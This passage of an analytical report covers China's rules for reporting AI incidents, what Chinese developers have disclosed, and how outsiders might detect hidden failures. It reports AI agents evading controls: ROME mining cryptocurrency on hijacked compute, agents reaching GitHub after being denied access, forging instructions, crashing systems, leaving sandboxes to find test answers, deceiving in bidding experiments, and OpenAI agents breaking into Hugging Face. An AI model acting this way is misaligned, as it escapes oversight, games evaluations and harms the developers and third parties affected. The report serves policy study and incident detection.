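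If the lawyers decided the break-in was an incident, they would still have to grade it. The threshold for leaked data refers to "citizens", which probably means Chinese ones, so a million foreign customers might not count. The threshold for economic loss is 5 million yuan, or about $700,000, but the published summaries do not specify whose loss counts. The foreign company might not yet know about the break-in, let alone its cost.

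If the company nevertheless decides that the incident is major, the news should travel as follows:

- At 10 a.m., one hour after the discovery, nobody outside the company has to know. The one-hour limit would apply only if critical information infrastructure were involved.
- By 1 p.m. the company must have told the Sichuan office of the CAC.
- By 2 p.m. the Sichuan office must have told the national CAC in Beijing. It must also have informed the other provincial departments concerned.

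The company should tell the police promptly if it suspects a crime, but the rules set no deadline in hours. It is harder to judge whether there was a crime if an AI agent acted without instructions, because hacking is normally a crime only if a person intended it.

If the company calls the incident "relatively large", it must still tell the Sichuan office by 1 p.m., but the office has no deadline for telling Beijing. If the company calls it "general", the Measures don't require it to tell anyone.

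This timetable includes no step for notifying the foreign company. The company might be entitled to notice as a harmed organisation under the data regulations, but those apply mainly to data handled in China, and the copying began on a server outside China. Otherwise it would have to discover the break-in itself, as Hugging Face did. The Measures also don't require the CAC to inform the company's government.

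The amended Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities use Chinese law to pursue foreigners abroad who endanger China's network security, and freeze their property if the consequences are serious. The law previously covered only foreigners who attacked critical information infrastructure and caused serious consequences.

### Near misses and loss of control

But if the company's security software stops the agent before it reaches the foreign server, the near miss is not an incident under the Measures, because they require actual harm.

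Other rules could still apply to the flaw that let the agent get so far. The Network Data Security Management Regulations require a company that finds a security defect in its product or service to report it within 24 hours if the defect threatens national security or the public interest. The 2021 rule on software flaws gives suppliers two days to report. But both rules cover products and services, and a sandbox that a company built only for its own training runs may be neither. A report under either rule would describe the flaw, but might leave out what the agent had tried to do with it.

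An AI agent might also ignore an order to stop, copy itself to another of the company's machines or deceive its testers while the network and every computer work normally. AI safety researchers would consider this loss of control alarming, but it is probably not an incident under the Measures because it has harmed neither the systems nor the data.

The ROME agent, which diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, is a borderline case. It arguably harmed the company's systems by using them without permission. But the case would be a general incident, and the company would not have to report it, unless the stolen computing power was worth 5 million yuan or the authorities saw a wider threat.

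The Measures therefore cover a much narrower range of events than Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition of an AI incident. A medical chatbot that gave dangerous advice could injure patients without harming a network. The CAC's form has boxes for malicious programs, cyberattacks, data problems, equipment faults and several other types of event, but none for an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. A company reporting such a case would have to tick "abnormal event" or "other", which would make these cases hard to count later.

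### Rules written for AI

Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, the law's first article on AI, commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. JETRO's guide describes it as a statement of principle that places no direct legal duty on most companies. Article 20 would not require an AI developer to report anything, though the government could base more detailed rules on it.

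The national cybersecurity standards committee has also published an emergency response guide for generative AI services, and the AI Safety Governance Framework sets out risks and recommended safeguards. Companies can use these documents to prepare for a failure. Both are advisory, so ignoring them would not in itself break the law.

A binding rule could require more than the Measures do without being much longer. It could list events such as an escape from a sandbox or an agent's unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, and require companies to report them even if nobody had suffered a loss. Companies would then spend less of the first four hours estimating damage in yuan. The regulator would receive more trivial reports and would need enough technical staff to sort them. China's health authorities also received more trivial reports when they made it easier to report unexplained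 pneumonia.

Few other countries have solved this problem. Using public information up to 31 August 2026, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries they studied were better prepared in their institutions than in technical testing or in checking that companies kept their promises. The most obvious gaps included reporting incidents, learning from them, and sharing information across borders.

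The study recommends using one organisation's findings to protect others. The report that Chinese companies must submit after 30 days could serve this purpose, since it has to cover causes and lessons. But the Measures do not require the CAC to share those lessons with other AI developers, in China or abroad.

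## What Chinese AI developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the state but seldom have to tell the public, so outsiders learn of failures at Chinese AI developers mainly from what the developers and university researchers choose to publish. By early October 2026 they had written about agents that cheated in tests, crashed company systems and, in one case, mined cryptocurrency. None had described an agent breaking into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's.

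### Failures in experiments

Chinese researchers publish a lot about how AI agents misbehave in experiments. In its 29 September 2026 review, Reuters identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits set for them. In one study, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents bid for simulated contracts. Agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions. Reuters noted that American models behaved similarly.

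Another Chinese study produced equally unflattering results. A team from a Beijing university and the state-owned operator China Mobile put ten leading models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious, and eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, reviewed this study and others like it in spring 2026 in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia AI's database holds more than 700 technical papers on AI safety that Chinese authors published between April 2023 and November 2025.

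The censors evidently do not stop researchers from publishing alarming results about AI. But most of the cases in the Reuters review were controlled experiments, so they provide little evidence of how companies report accidents. A company that has had an accident has to explain its own mistake, whereas a researcher who provokes a failure on purpose is reporting a successful experiment, often on somebody else's model.

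### How the ROME incident became public

The best-documented accident involved ROME, the Alibaba-linked agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Its developers described the incident in a technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025). Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers where they were training the agent. They first suspected a faulty setting or an outside hacker. But the violations recurred, and when the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the agent's actions had caused the violations.

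| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Unknown, before 31 December 2025 | The firewall raises the alarm |
| 31 December 2025 | The developers publish their paper |
| January 2026 | They revise it |
| Early March 2026 | Alexander Long, the head of an AI company called Pluralis, posts the passage on X |
| 7 March 2026 | Axios reports the incident |

The account was therefore public for 66 days before the press noticed it. It took up a few paragraphs in a long paper about training methods, and the abstract did not mention it. Long called it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report", according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

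ROME's developers deserve some credit for volunteering a failure that outsiders did not know about, which none of the companies in the seven data and product scandals from 2017 to 2025 had done. They wrote that the mining had created "clear legal and reputational exposure". They also had a reason to publish, because the incident helped to explain why they later created training data on safety.

Their account does not give the date of the first alarm, the amount of computing power the agent took or the owner of the outside machine it connected to. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and The Block both noted that neither the developers nor Alibaba immediately replied to questions, so reporters could not supply these details. The delay between the event and the paper is unknown and could be anything from weeks to many months.

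The incident also shows how databases of AI accidents can mislead. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is dated 7 March, when the press covered the accident. Anyone who calculated delays from the monitor would conclude that the accident became known on the day it happened. The monitor's automatically generated explanation of why the case qualified begins with an unrelated lawsuit over a chatbot and a user's delusions, which Axios had mentioned in the same article as ROME.

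### What six developers admitted

Colville went through the technical papers of six Chinese developers to see which security failures they admitted. Most began with reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well on a task without doing it as intended. In a well-known example from OpenAI researchers in 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets for points without finishing the race. An agent with internet access can cheat by looking for the answers online.

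- **DeepSeek** gave the fullest account. Its agents reached GitHub, a website where programmers share code, after the company had denied them access. They also tried to forge official instructions and brought down internal systems. Reuters reports that DeepSeek tightened its access controls as a result.
- **Moonshot** wrote that early versions of its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems during training because capable agents "explore more aggressively". It did not mention agents leaving the sandbox to look for answers.
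- **Z.ai and Xiaomi** both reported that agents had used the network access available in their sandboxes to search for answers outside the test.
- **Alibaba** published a paper in June 2026 in which its Qwen team called reward hacking inevitable under sustained training. In late September another Alibaba team reported that the company's newest model, Qwen3.8, had tried to leave its sandbox for answers. The team did not measure whether such attempts succeeded.
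- **MiniMax** was the least open. It discussed reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but not whether its agents had tried to get out of a sandbox.

DeepSeek's admission is the most striking, partly because the head of the company put his name to it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder and chief executive, is a co-author of a recent DeepSeek paper that calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg column reprinted in The Korea Times. An agent that brings down a company's systems has done harm, so this was arguably an AI incident rather than a near miss, although the company seems to have been the only victim.

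Moonshot's silence is more suggestive, because an outsider noticed within weeks a habit of Kimi K3 that Moonshot had probably seen in its own tests and had not written about. In August 2026 an American start-up, Frontier Security, tested the model in a sandbox that the start-up's staff had set up incorrectly, so that the model could reach a list of selected websites. It went straight to GitHub. The Bloomberg column describes this as exploiting a loophole, which sounds more dramatic than Colville's account, since the testers had left the route open.

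Alibaba tested models from four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox. Alibaba was more willing to publish this result about a rival than Moonshot was to publish its own results. If other developers also publish tests of their rivals' models, competition could become a useful source of information about Chinese models. It is less useful for learning about accidents, because a rival can test a published model but can't read another company's training logs.

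None of the papers describes an agent breaking through a properly configured sandbox or causing a security incident at another organisation, and Colville found no outside tester who had shown that either had happened. The developer usually decides whether a sandbox was properly configured, so if an agent gets out through a connection that engineers forgot to close, the company can call it a configuration mistake rather than an escape.

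In the American case, OpenAI's agents first got out of their sandbox through an internal tool for installing software, which the company had allowed to use the internet. Several Chinese developers have described agents taking a similar first step. The serious difference is that OpenAI's agents then broke into somebody else's computers.

Technical papers are also a slow way to report accidents. Companies usually publish them when a model is ready, so readers learn of a training failure only after the engineers have dealt with it. ROME's developers and DeepSeek both described a problem together with their solution. A company would be much less inclined to write about an accident it did not understand or could not fix.

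### Z.ai's register of software flaws

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, announced its GLM-5.3 model and launched a website listing flaws that its models had found in other people's software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai claimed its models had found more than 2,400 flaws.

Z.ai's register gave a total of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and rated 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. The oldest dated from 1981. Only 53 of the flaws, about 2%, were public. Z.ai had good reason to hold back the rest if the suppliers had not yet fixed them.

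Z.ai had removed the register by early October. Its website now promises to publish future findings through the state's vulnerability databases, according to Colville, who concludes that Chinese developers can disclose only what the government lets them. That is plausible, but he doesn't cite an order to remove the register, and Z.ai's lawyers could have made the decision themselves after the industry ministry sanctioned Alibaba Cloud over Log4j. Five of the six newest entries on the register's front page already had numbers from a Chinese national database, so the authorities were receiving at least some of the findings before Z.ai removed it.

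The loss of the register does not directly affect reporting on AI incidents, because it covered flaws in products such as Linux and Apple's Safari browser and would not have included an accident with one of Z.ai's own agents. But Z.ai stopped publishing the register within two months, even though it listed flaws in other developers' products, so the company is unlikely to voluntarily disclose a serious mistake of its own.

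### The coding assistant that uploaded its users' files

In September, Chinese programmers discovered that ZCode, Z.ai's coding assistant, was copying their projects to Alibaba's cloud servers without permission. One of them, known as Ferstar, found that the program had tried 564 times to upload a 313-megabyte archive of his files. Those attempts failed, but the program did upload a much smaller file, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes*. The feature was on by default, and users could not switch it off.

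The programmers posted their findings on social media in the week of 14 September. Z.ai apologised on Friday 18 September and said it had fixed the problem and deleted the data. Users could not check this, because only Z.ai had the key to the encrypted files. The following Monday, it apologised again, disabled some features and published the program's source code. A Reuters report in the Indian Express, *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*, called this a "rare public disclosure of a security breach by a Chinese AI lab".

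The company quickly confirmed the uploads, but only after its customers had revealed them. Because it did not disclose them voluntarily, this case resembles the Tencent and 360 scandals more than ROME. An ordinary product feature had also failed, and there is no suggestion that an AI agent acted on its own.

Z.ai then brought in two outside assessors, the Chinese security firm NSFOCUS and a standards institute affiliated with the industry ministry. Z.ai said the assessors had confirmed that the users' code was gone. On 24 September it announced that its security overhaul was complete and that it had removed the parts of ZCode that could upload projects, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026).

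Outsiders still don't know how long users' files were at risk. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the researcher who found the uploads, the published code lacked its commit history, the dated record of every change to a program. With that record, outsiders could have seen when Z.ai added the feature and worked out how long it had been running. They do know that the apology came a few days after the first complaints.

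One user, a firm called Chengming Technology, claimed that ZCode had uploaded six of its workspaces, including passwords and employees' personal information, but withdrew the claim three days later, citing "wrong evidence". The firm did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so it is hard to know whether it had made a mistake or wanted to avoid a public dispute.

### What officials and executives say

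The most direct official comment came on 1 September 2026 from Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau. She said that incidents in which models had escaped from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks" and called for a "high degree of vigilance". She said major technology companies had disclosed the incidents but did not say whether the companies were American or Chinese. She was most likely referring to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published such cases that summer.

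Two weeks later the authorities released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns of agents that deceive their testers, hide what they can do and exploit weaknesses in isolated computer environments. Chinese officials clearly know what kind of accident to look for, but they have not said whether any company has reported one.

Some people in the industry think Chinese models are not yet capable enough for failures this serious. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in September that Chinese developers might have to advance further before they encountered such cases. In July, CAC officials had told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models. If that estimate was right and Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would match the American models of July between October 2026 and January 2027, and the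 gap would soon no longer explain the lack of incidents.

Z.ai's results suggest that the gap is already small in some skills. The company said that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, while Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, scored 83.8%. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. CNA cautioned that nobody had independently verified the results. Z.ai still took the danger seriously enough to delay the model's public release for about two weeks while it completed security checks.

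ROME also fits poorly with Xu's argument because it was a fairly small model. It had 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and used about 3 billion of them at a time. An agent does not have to be among the world's best to do something its developers never authorised. Greater ability mainly affects how far it gets before somebody stops it.

### The American record

American developers have disclosed more than Chinese ones, but they have not been fully open either. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced the attack. In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Users have also alleged that American coding tools send their data without consent. Tom's Hardware cites reports that, earlier in 2026, a coding tool from Elon Musk's xAI behaved much like ZCode.

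ROME's developers, by contrast, reported an accident that no outsider had detected. The Hugging Face case is not fair evidence that Chinese companies hide failures that American companies would disclose voluntarily.

The larger difference is what happens after a company says too little. Reuters notes that Chinese AI companies have not faced the same public scrutiny, or the same warnings from their own employees and senior executives. Colville says many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy, and doubts that a Chinese victim could be relied on to speak up as Hugging Face did.

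Chinese developers also have a political reason to be cautious about disclosure. Chinese researchers and state media have responded to American calls for a slowdown by arguing that it could preserve America's lead. A Chinese company that disclosed an incident like the one involving Hugging Face would weaken that argument, and its managers would know this when deciding what to publish.

### Has nothing happened, or has nobody published it?

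There is a reasonable case that Chinese developers have had no accident as serious as the one at Hugging Face. Their best models were somewhat behind in the summer of 2026. Reuters and Colville both looked for such an accident and found none. The developers have also published embarrassing failures, which suggests they do not hide everything.

The argument that developers conceal incidents, or at least stay silent about them, rests on how easy it would be. ROME became known because its developers chose to include a few paragraphs in a paper, and outsiders would not have noticed if they had left them out. Moonshot and MiniMax said nothing about a problem that several competitors had described. A company could also have reported a serious accident to the CAC, as the rules require, without the public learning of it.

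How much the lack of reported accidents shows depends on how likely an accident would be to become public. For illustration, an observer might start with a 30% estimate that a Chinese developer has had a serious AI accident. If half of such accidents become public, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 18% (0.15 divided by 0.85). If only one in ten becomes public, the estimate should fall only to about 28%.

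A foreign victim would be free to announce an attack, so the lack of public reports is fairly good evidence that no Chinese AI agent has done conspicuous damage abroad. It is much weaker evidence that no accidents have happened inside a developer's own network, or at a Chinese victim that had reason to keep quiet.

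## How outsiders could detect an undisclosed AI incident

Foreign researchers have sometimes uncovered what Chinese officials would not disclose. They used obituaries and internet searches to estimate deaths in the COVID-19 wave of 2022–23, and satellite photographs to find a submarine that apparently sank in Wuhan in 2024. Some of their methods would also work for an AI incident.

### Counting deaths without the death records

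China dropped its "zero-Covid" controls on 7 December 2022, and about 90% of the population caught the virus in the following weeks. In early January the official death toll since the change was 37, according to CTV News' *Satellite images capture crowding at China's crematoriums and funeral homes*. The authorities later reported about 60,000 deaths in health facilities up to 12 January. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023) gives the official total for hospital deaths as 83,150 by 9 February.

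The satellite company Maxar photographed what seemed to be a new parking area at a funeral home outside Beijing, and queues of vehicles at funeral homes in five other cities. The pictures appeared within weeks and made the official toll of 37 hard to believe, but nobody could use them to count the dead.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal times. They counted obituaries from two universities in Beijing and one in Harbin, which publish one for every current or retired employee who dies. In December 2022, deaths at the Beijing universities were about five times the expected number. In both regions, Baidu searches for terms such as "crematorium" and "funeral parlour" had risen and fallen with the deaths, so the researchers used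 these searches to estimate deaths in the rest of the country.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that searches rose by 200% in Beijing and deaths rose by 100%. In a province where searches rose by 100%, the method would put the rise in deaths at 50%. If that province normally had 40,000 deaths in those months, the estimate would be 20,000 excess deaths.

The estimate for the whole country was 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.71 million to 4.43 million, partly because the three universities had only 203 deaths in total in those two months. The estimate could be too high because university staff are older than the general population, or too low because they are better off.

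Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, reviewed the published research and found four national estimates:

| Method | Population and months | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for mourning and funeral terms | Everyone, December to February | 713,000 |
| Obituaries of senior engineers | City residents, December and January | 917,000 |
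| Household survey | Everyone, December and January | 1.35 million |
| University obituaries and searches | Aged 30 and over, December and January | 1.87 million |

The reviewers rated all four as having a high risk of bias. Even so, the lowest estimate is more than eight times the official hospital total. Concealment does not explain the whole gap, because the official total left out people who died at home, and excess deaths include some that the virus did not cause.

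Chinese sources later supplied some direct evidence. One study used a Shanghai district's official death register, which recorded 20,990 deaths in 11 weeks, when the researchers would have expected about 7,650. In July 2023 Zhejiang province reported 171,000 cremations for the first quarter, 73% more than a year earlier. The province had removed the figure by the following Monday, according to The Irish Times' *China deletes data on Covid-19 deaths* (2023). A New York Times report in the NZ Herald says that an article about the figure by the Chinese magazine Caixin also disappeared.

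Foreign researchers were able to copy Zhejiang's cremation figure in those few days. The province had about 72,000 more cremations than a year earlier and has about one twenty-first of China's population, so a similar rise nationwide would mean about 1.5 million extra deaths. The civil affairs ministry had also left the national cremation figures for late 2022 out of its annual report, according to The Peninsula.

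These methods worked because each death left records with several organisations, such as an employer, a search engine and a crematorium. The organisations kept these records for their own purposes, and the censors would have had to find and remove every record to hide the wave of deaths.

### The submarine at Wuhan

In spring 2024 commercial satellites photographed a new submarine at the Wuchang shipyard near Wuhan. TWZ's *China’s New Nuclear Submarine Sank During Mysterious Incident In Wuhan* (2024) reports that a submarine was at the pier on 29 May and that four crane barges had taken its place by 12 June. An image from 15 June appears to show a submarine partly or wholly under water, surrounded by floating barriers to contain leaks. The barges had gone by early July.

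Thomas Shugart, a former US submarine officer, noticed the cranes and posted about them that summer. He suspected an accident but did not know that the submarine might be nuclear-powered. American officials confirmed the sinking more than three months after the June image, in the Wall Street Journal report *China's Newest Nuclear Submarine Sank, Setting Back Its Military Modernization* (Gordon, 2024). China's foreign ministry said the next day that it was not familiar with the matter, according to CBS News' *New Chinese nuclear attack submarine sank, U.S. official says* (2024).

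Much about the sinking is still uncertain. American officials did not know whether anyone had died, and it was unclear whether the reactor contained fuel. Kirchberger and Carlson (2025), in *Neither Fish Nor Fowl*, doubted that the vessel was a nuclear attack submarine, because it was too small and the shipyard had never built one. They thought it might be a conventional submarine with a small auxiliary reactor. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) mentions the sinking in one sentence, as a possible result of corruption in procurement. Naval News' *Reviewing The Chinese Navy In 2025* found no new verified information about the submarine that year.

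Outsiders can also wrongly conclude that an accident has happened. Sadler (2024), in *China's Great Submarine Sinking*, recalls reports from 2023 that China had lost a nuclear submarine in the Yellow Sea. Some cited British government sources, but no satellite image or rescue activity supported the story.

### Archives of deleted posts

Several groups abroad save what Chinese censors remove. The Star's *As China’s Internet disappears, ‘we lose parts of our collective memory’* (2024) describes GreatFire, which runs websites that give access to censored material, and the China Unofficial Archives, which preserves blogs, films and documents. China Digital Times archives deleted posts, summarises the new additions every month, and publishes leaked censorship directives.

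If posts about one hospital's computers disappeared from several platforms on the same evening, someone probably ordered their removal. A leaked directive naming an AI company would be better evidence, though it might be worded imprecisely and might not explain what happened.

Archives contain only the posts that somebody copied before they were deleted. In May 2024, WeChat removed an essay about the disappearance of old Chinese websites within a day of being published. If the few engineers who knew about an AI accident never wrote about it online, the archives would have no record of it.

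### Traces an AI incident might leave

An AI incident could leave at least seven kinds of trace. The times below are rough guesses, because no concealed Chinese AI incident has become public.

| Trace | What it could reveal | How soon | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim abroad reports a break-in | What the intruder did and copied | Days to months | Ordinary hackers |
| A foreign network or cloud company sees strange traffic | The addresses, times and targets | Hours to days | Hackers, hijacked computers, a security test |
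| A public service fails | Where it failed and for how long | Minutes | A power cut, a bad update, a cyberattack |
| A developer suddenly withdraws a model or the interface through which customers' software uses it | Which model has a problem | Minutes to hours | Too little computing power, a business decision, an order about content |
| Censors delete posts | The subject and the date | Hours to weeks | Routine caution by platforms |
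| Managers disappear, or a public body buys urgent repairs | Who may be responsible, or what broke | Weeks to a year | Corruption, office politics, planned upgrades |
| Outsiders test an openly released model | How the model tends to misbehave | Weeks after its release | A mistake in setting up the test |

A foreign victim would usually be the best source, because it has records that Chinese censors can't delete. It would have more direct evidence than foreign partners such as Fonterra or Framatome, which depended on what the Chinese company told them. But the victim has to notice the break-in first, and it may prefer not to tell its customers.

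Researchers could use search data to study a large outage, much as they did with the COVID-19 wave. If an AI agent stopped a payment service in one province, searches there for "payment failed" should rise within minutes. By comparing these searches with normal levels, outsiders could estimate where the failure began and how far it spread. But they could not tell from the searches whether an AI agent or a faulty cable had caused it.

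Personnel changes are slow and ambiguous evidence. The US Department of Defense tracks purges in the Chinese military partly by noting which officers miss public events. Chinese authorities detained a former commander of the missile forces and a former chief of staff in summer 2023, but the Party did not formally expel them until July 2024. The head of an AI laboratory could similarly disappear, and outsiders might wait a year to learn whether the cause was an AI accident or bribery.

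Warnings in the official press are also hard to interpret. On 30 September 2026 Zeng Yi warned in Study Times, a newspaper for Party officials, that AI could cause a disaster comparable to Chernobyl, and criticised covering up problems, Colville reported. Zeng cited the trouble that OpenAI and Anthropic had had with their agents, which is enough to explain the article without a hidden accident in China.

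Tests of open models can show that a model tends to look for a way out of its sandbox, as Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 did, but they can't show that it ever got out at the company that developed it. The company may also have trained the worst behaviour out of the model before releasing it.

Most of these traces are weak evidence on their own but much stronger together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers suddenly withdraw a model 50 times a year, and that one of these withdrawals follows a serious accident. The chance that a given withdrawal followed an accident would be 2%. If censors delete posts about the model after 60% of accidents and 5% of ordinary withdrawals, seeing such deletions as well would raise the chance to about 20%. If a foreign network company also reported strange traffic, which happens after 30% of accidents and 1% of ordinary withdrawals, the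 chance would be about 88%.

This calculation assumes that the traces arise independently. If censors deleted the posts only because of the foreign company's report, the deletions would add little evidence of an incident.

### Why AI incidents are harder to detect

An AI incident can be harder for outsiders to detect than an explosion, which satellites can photograph, or an epidemic, which sends patients to many hospitals. Satellite images of a data centre don't show whether its AI agents are acting as intended. The best evidence of what an agent did is in the developer's logs, and there may be no damage to prompt anyone else to investigate.

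Even a victim with good evidence could mistake an AI agent for a human hacker. Both can exploit the same software flaws, use stolen passwords and work through computers in other countries. Even a very fast attack could come from a human hacker using automated tools or AI agents.

The intruder's apparent goal is a better clue. An agent that wanted the answers to a test might ignore bank details and copy only files about the test. It might also leave its instructions, or notes to itself, on the victim's computer. Such evidence would suggest that an AI agent carried out the attack, but it wouldn't show whether somebody had told it to.

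Often only the developer can tell whether an AI agent caused an incident. Even ROME's developers needed training records that no outsider had to identify their agent as the cause.

OpenAI eventually confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A Chinese developer in the same position could say nothing and let the victim blame criminals or Chinese state hackers. State hackers could also falsely blame an escaped AI agent. In either case, foreign investigators would need the developer's records to check what happened, and they would probably not get them.

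### Which incidents could stay hidden

A serious attack that visibly damaged a foreign company would be hard to hide. The victim could announce it within days, although proving that a Chinese company's AI agent was responsible might take months or be impossible. If an agent quietly copied files and left, the victim may never notice.

The Chinese authorities could not hide a long failure of payments, electricity or mobile phones in a large city. Millions of people would notice, and foreigners would soon hear about it from relatives and business partners. The authorities could still hide an AI agent's role in the failure by blaming a software fault.

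Deaths would be hard to hide if many people died in one place, such as an AI-controlled chemical plant, but scattered deaths would be much easier to miss. Xiao and colleagues estimate that about 650,000 people aged 30 and over normally die each month in winter. If a medical chatbot's bad advice killed 500 patients across China in one month, deaths would rise by less than 0.1%, far too little for obituaries or searches to reveal.

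A training failure that damaged only the developer's own systems could stay secret indefinitely. So could a near miss, because outsiders would have no damage to investigate. Outsiders would probably learn of either only if the developer published it, as ROME's developer did, or an employee leaked it.

Military AI failures would be even harder to discover. Shugart could spot the submarine accident because the repair needed four large crane barges on an open river. If a targeting system mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy during an exercise and an officer stopped it in time, there would be nothing to photograph, and the log would probably be a state secret.

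## Would Beijing tell other governments?

Outsiders would be unlikely to discover some AI accidents in China, so other governments would depend on Beijing to warn them. In September 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By mid-November neither government had published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one or the name of the office that would answer.

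### The agreement and what followed

China and the United States issued statements on 26 September, after a summit in Washington. China's foreign ministry wrote that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They had also agreed on a China-US AI Dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described much the same outcome but called the technology "super intelligence". It claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement used "AI".

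Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would let the two governments alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list these subjects, and that nobody had announced what either side should do after an alert.

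The descriptions differ somewhat on how serious an incident must be. The Chinese statement covers incidents of any size, while Bessent referred only to serious ones and the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News to major emergencies. ROME's cryptocurrency mining would probably count under the Chinese wording but might be too minor for the other two. Bessent also described each government reporting incidents that involve its own models, which would make China responsible for reporting what a Chinese agent had done abroad.

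According to United Daily News, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired a first dialogue in September, and the date of the second was 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri proposing that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the incident channel. The next day Bessent told an American broadcaster that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this.

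American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The foreign ministry led the Chinese team, with support from the CAC and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China seemed to value the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while Washington treated them as a way to manage risks. If so, Beijing may be reluctant to disrupt such talks by disclosing an accident.

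### What Beijing could gain from a warning

Beijing's best reason to warn other governments is to keep them from mistaking an accident for an attack. If a Chinese AI agent got into an American power company's network, the intrusion would look much like the work of state hackers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

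A warning would be much more convincing if it came before the victim noticed the break-in. An early warning would ruin a spying operation, so Beijing would rarely send a false one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American investigators trace 100 break-ins to China, of which state hackers carried out 90 and runaway AI agents 10. If Beijing waits until the break-ins are discovered, then blames runaway agents for all 10 accidents and 30 of the state operations, its explanation is true in 10 of 40 cases, or 25%. If it instead sends early warnings about five of the accidents and one state operation, five of the six warnings are true, or about 83%.

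China might also need help. If an agent had copied itself onto rented computers in the United States, an American cloud company could shut them down within minutes, but the Chinese police would have no power to. In return, the developer could explain how the agent worked and where else it might have copied itself.

Beijing would lose little by reporting an incident that was about to become public anyway. But a government that reports for this reason tends to warn others late, as China did with Russia after the Songhua spill.

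China also wants to lead in AI governance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and promptly reporting an accident of its own would strengthen China's case for leading one. But Beijing could decide that admitting an accident would damage its reputation more than silence would, particularly while the best-known failures are American.

### What a warning could cost

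For Beijing, the most concrete risk of disclosure is tighter American controls on technology. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department published rules restricting China's remote use of advanced AI chips in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Bessent argued that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China admitted that a Chinese AI agent had broken into an American company, Bessent would have a new argument for those controls.

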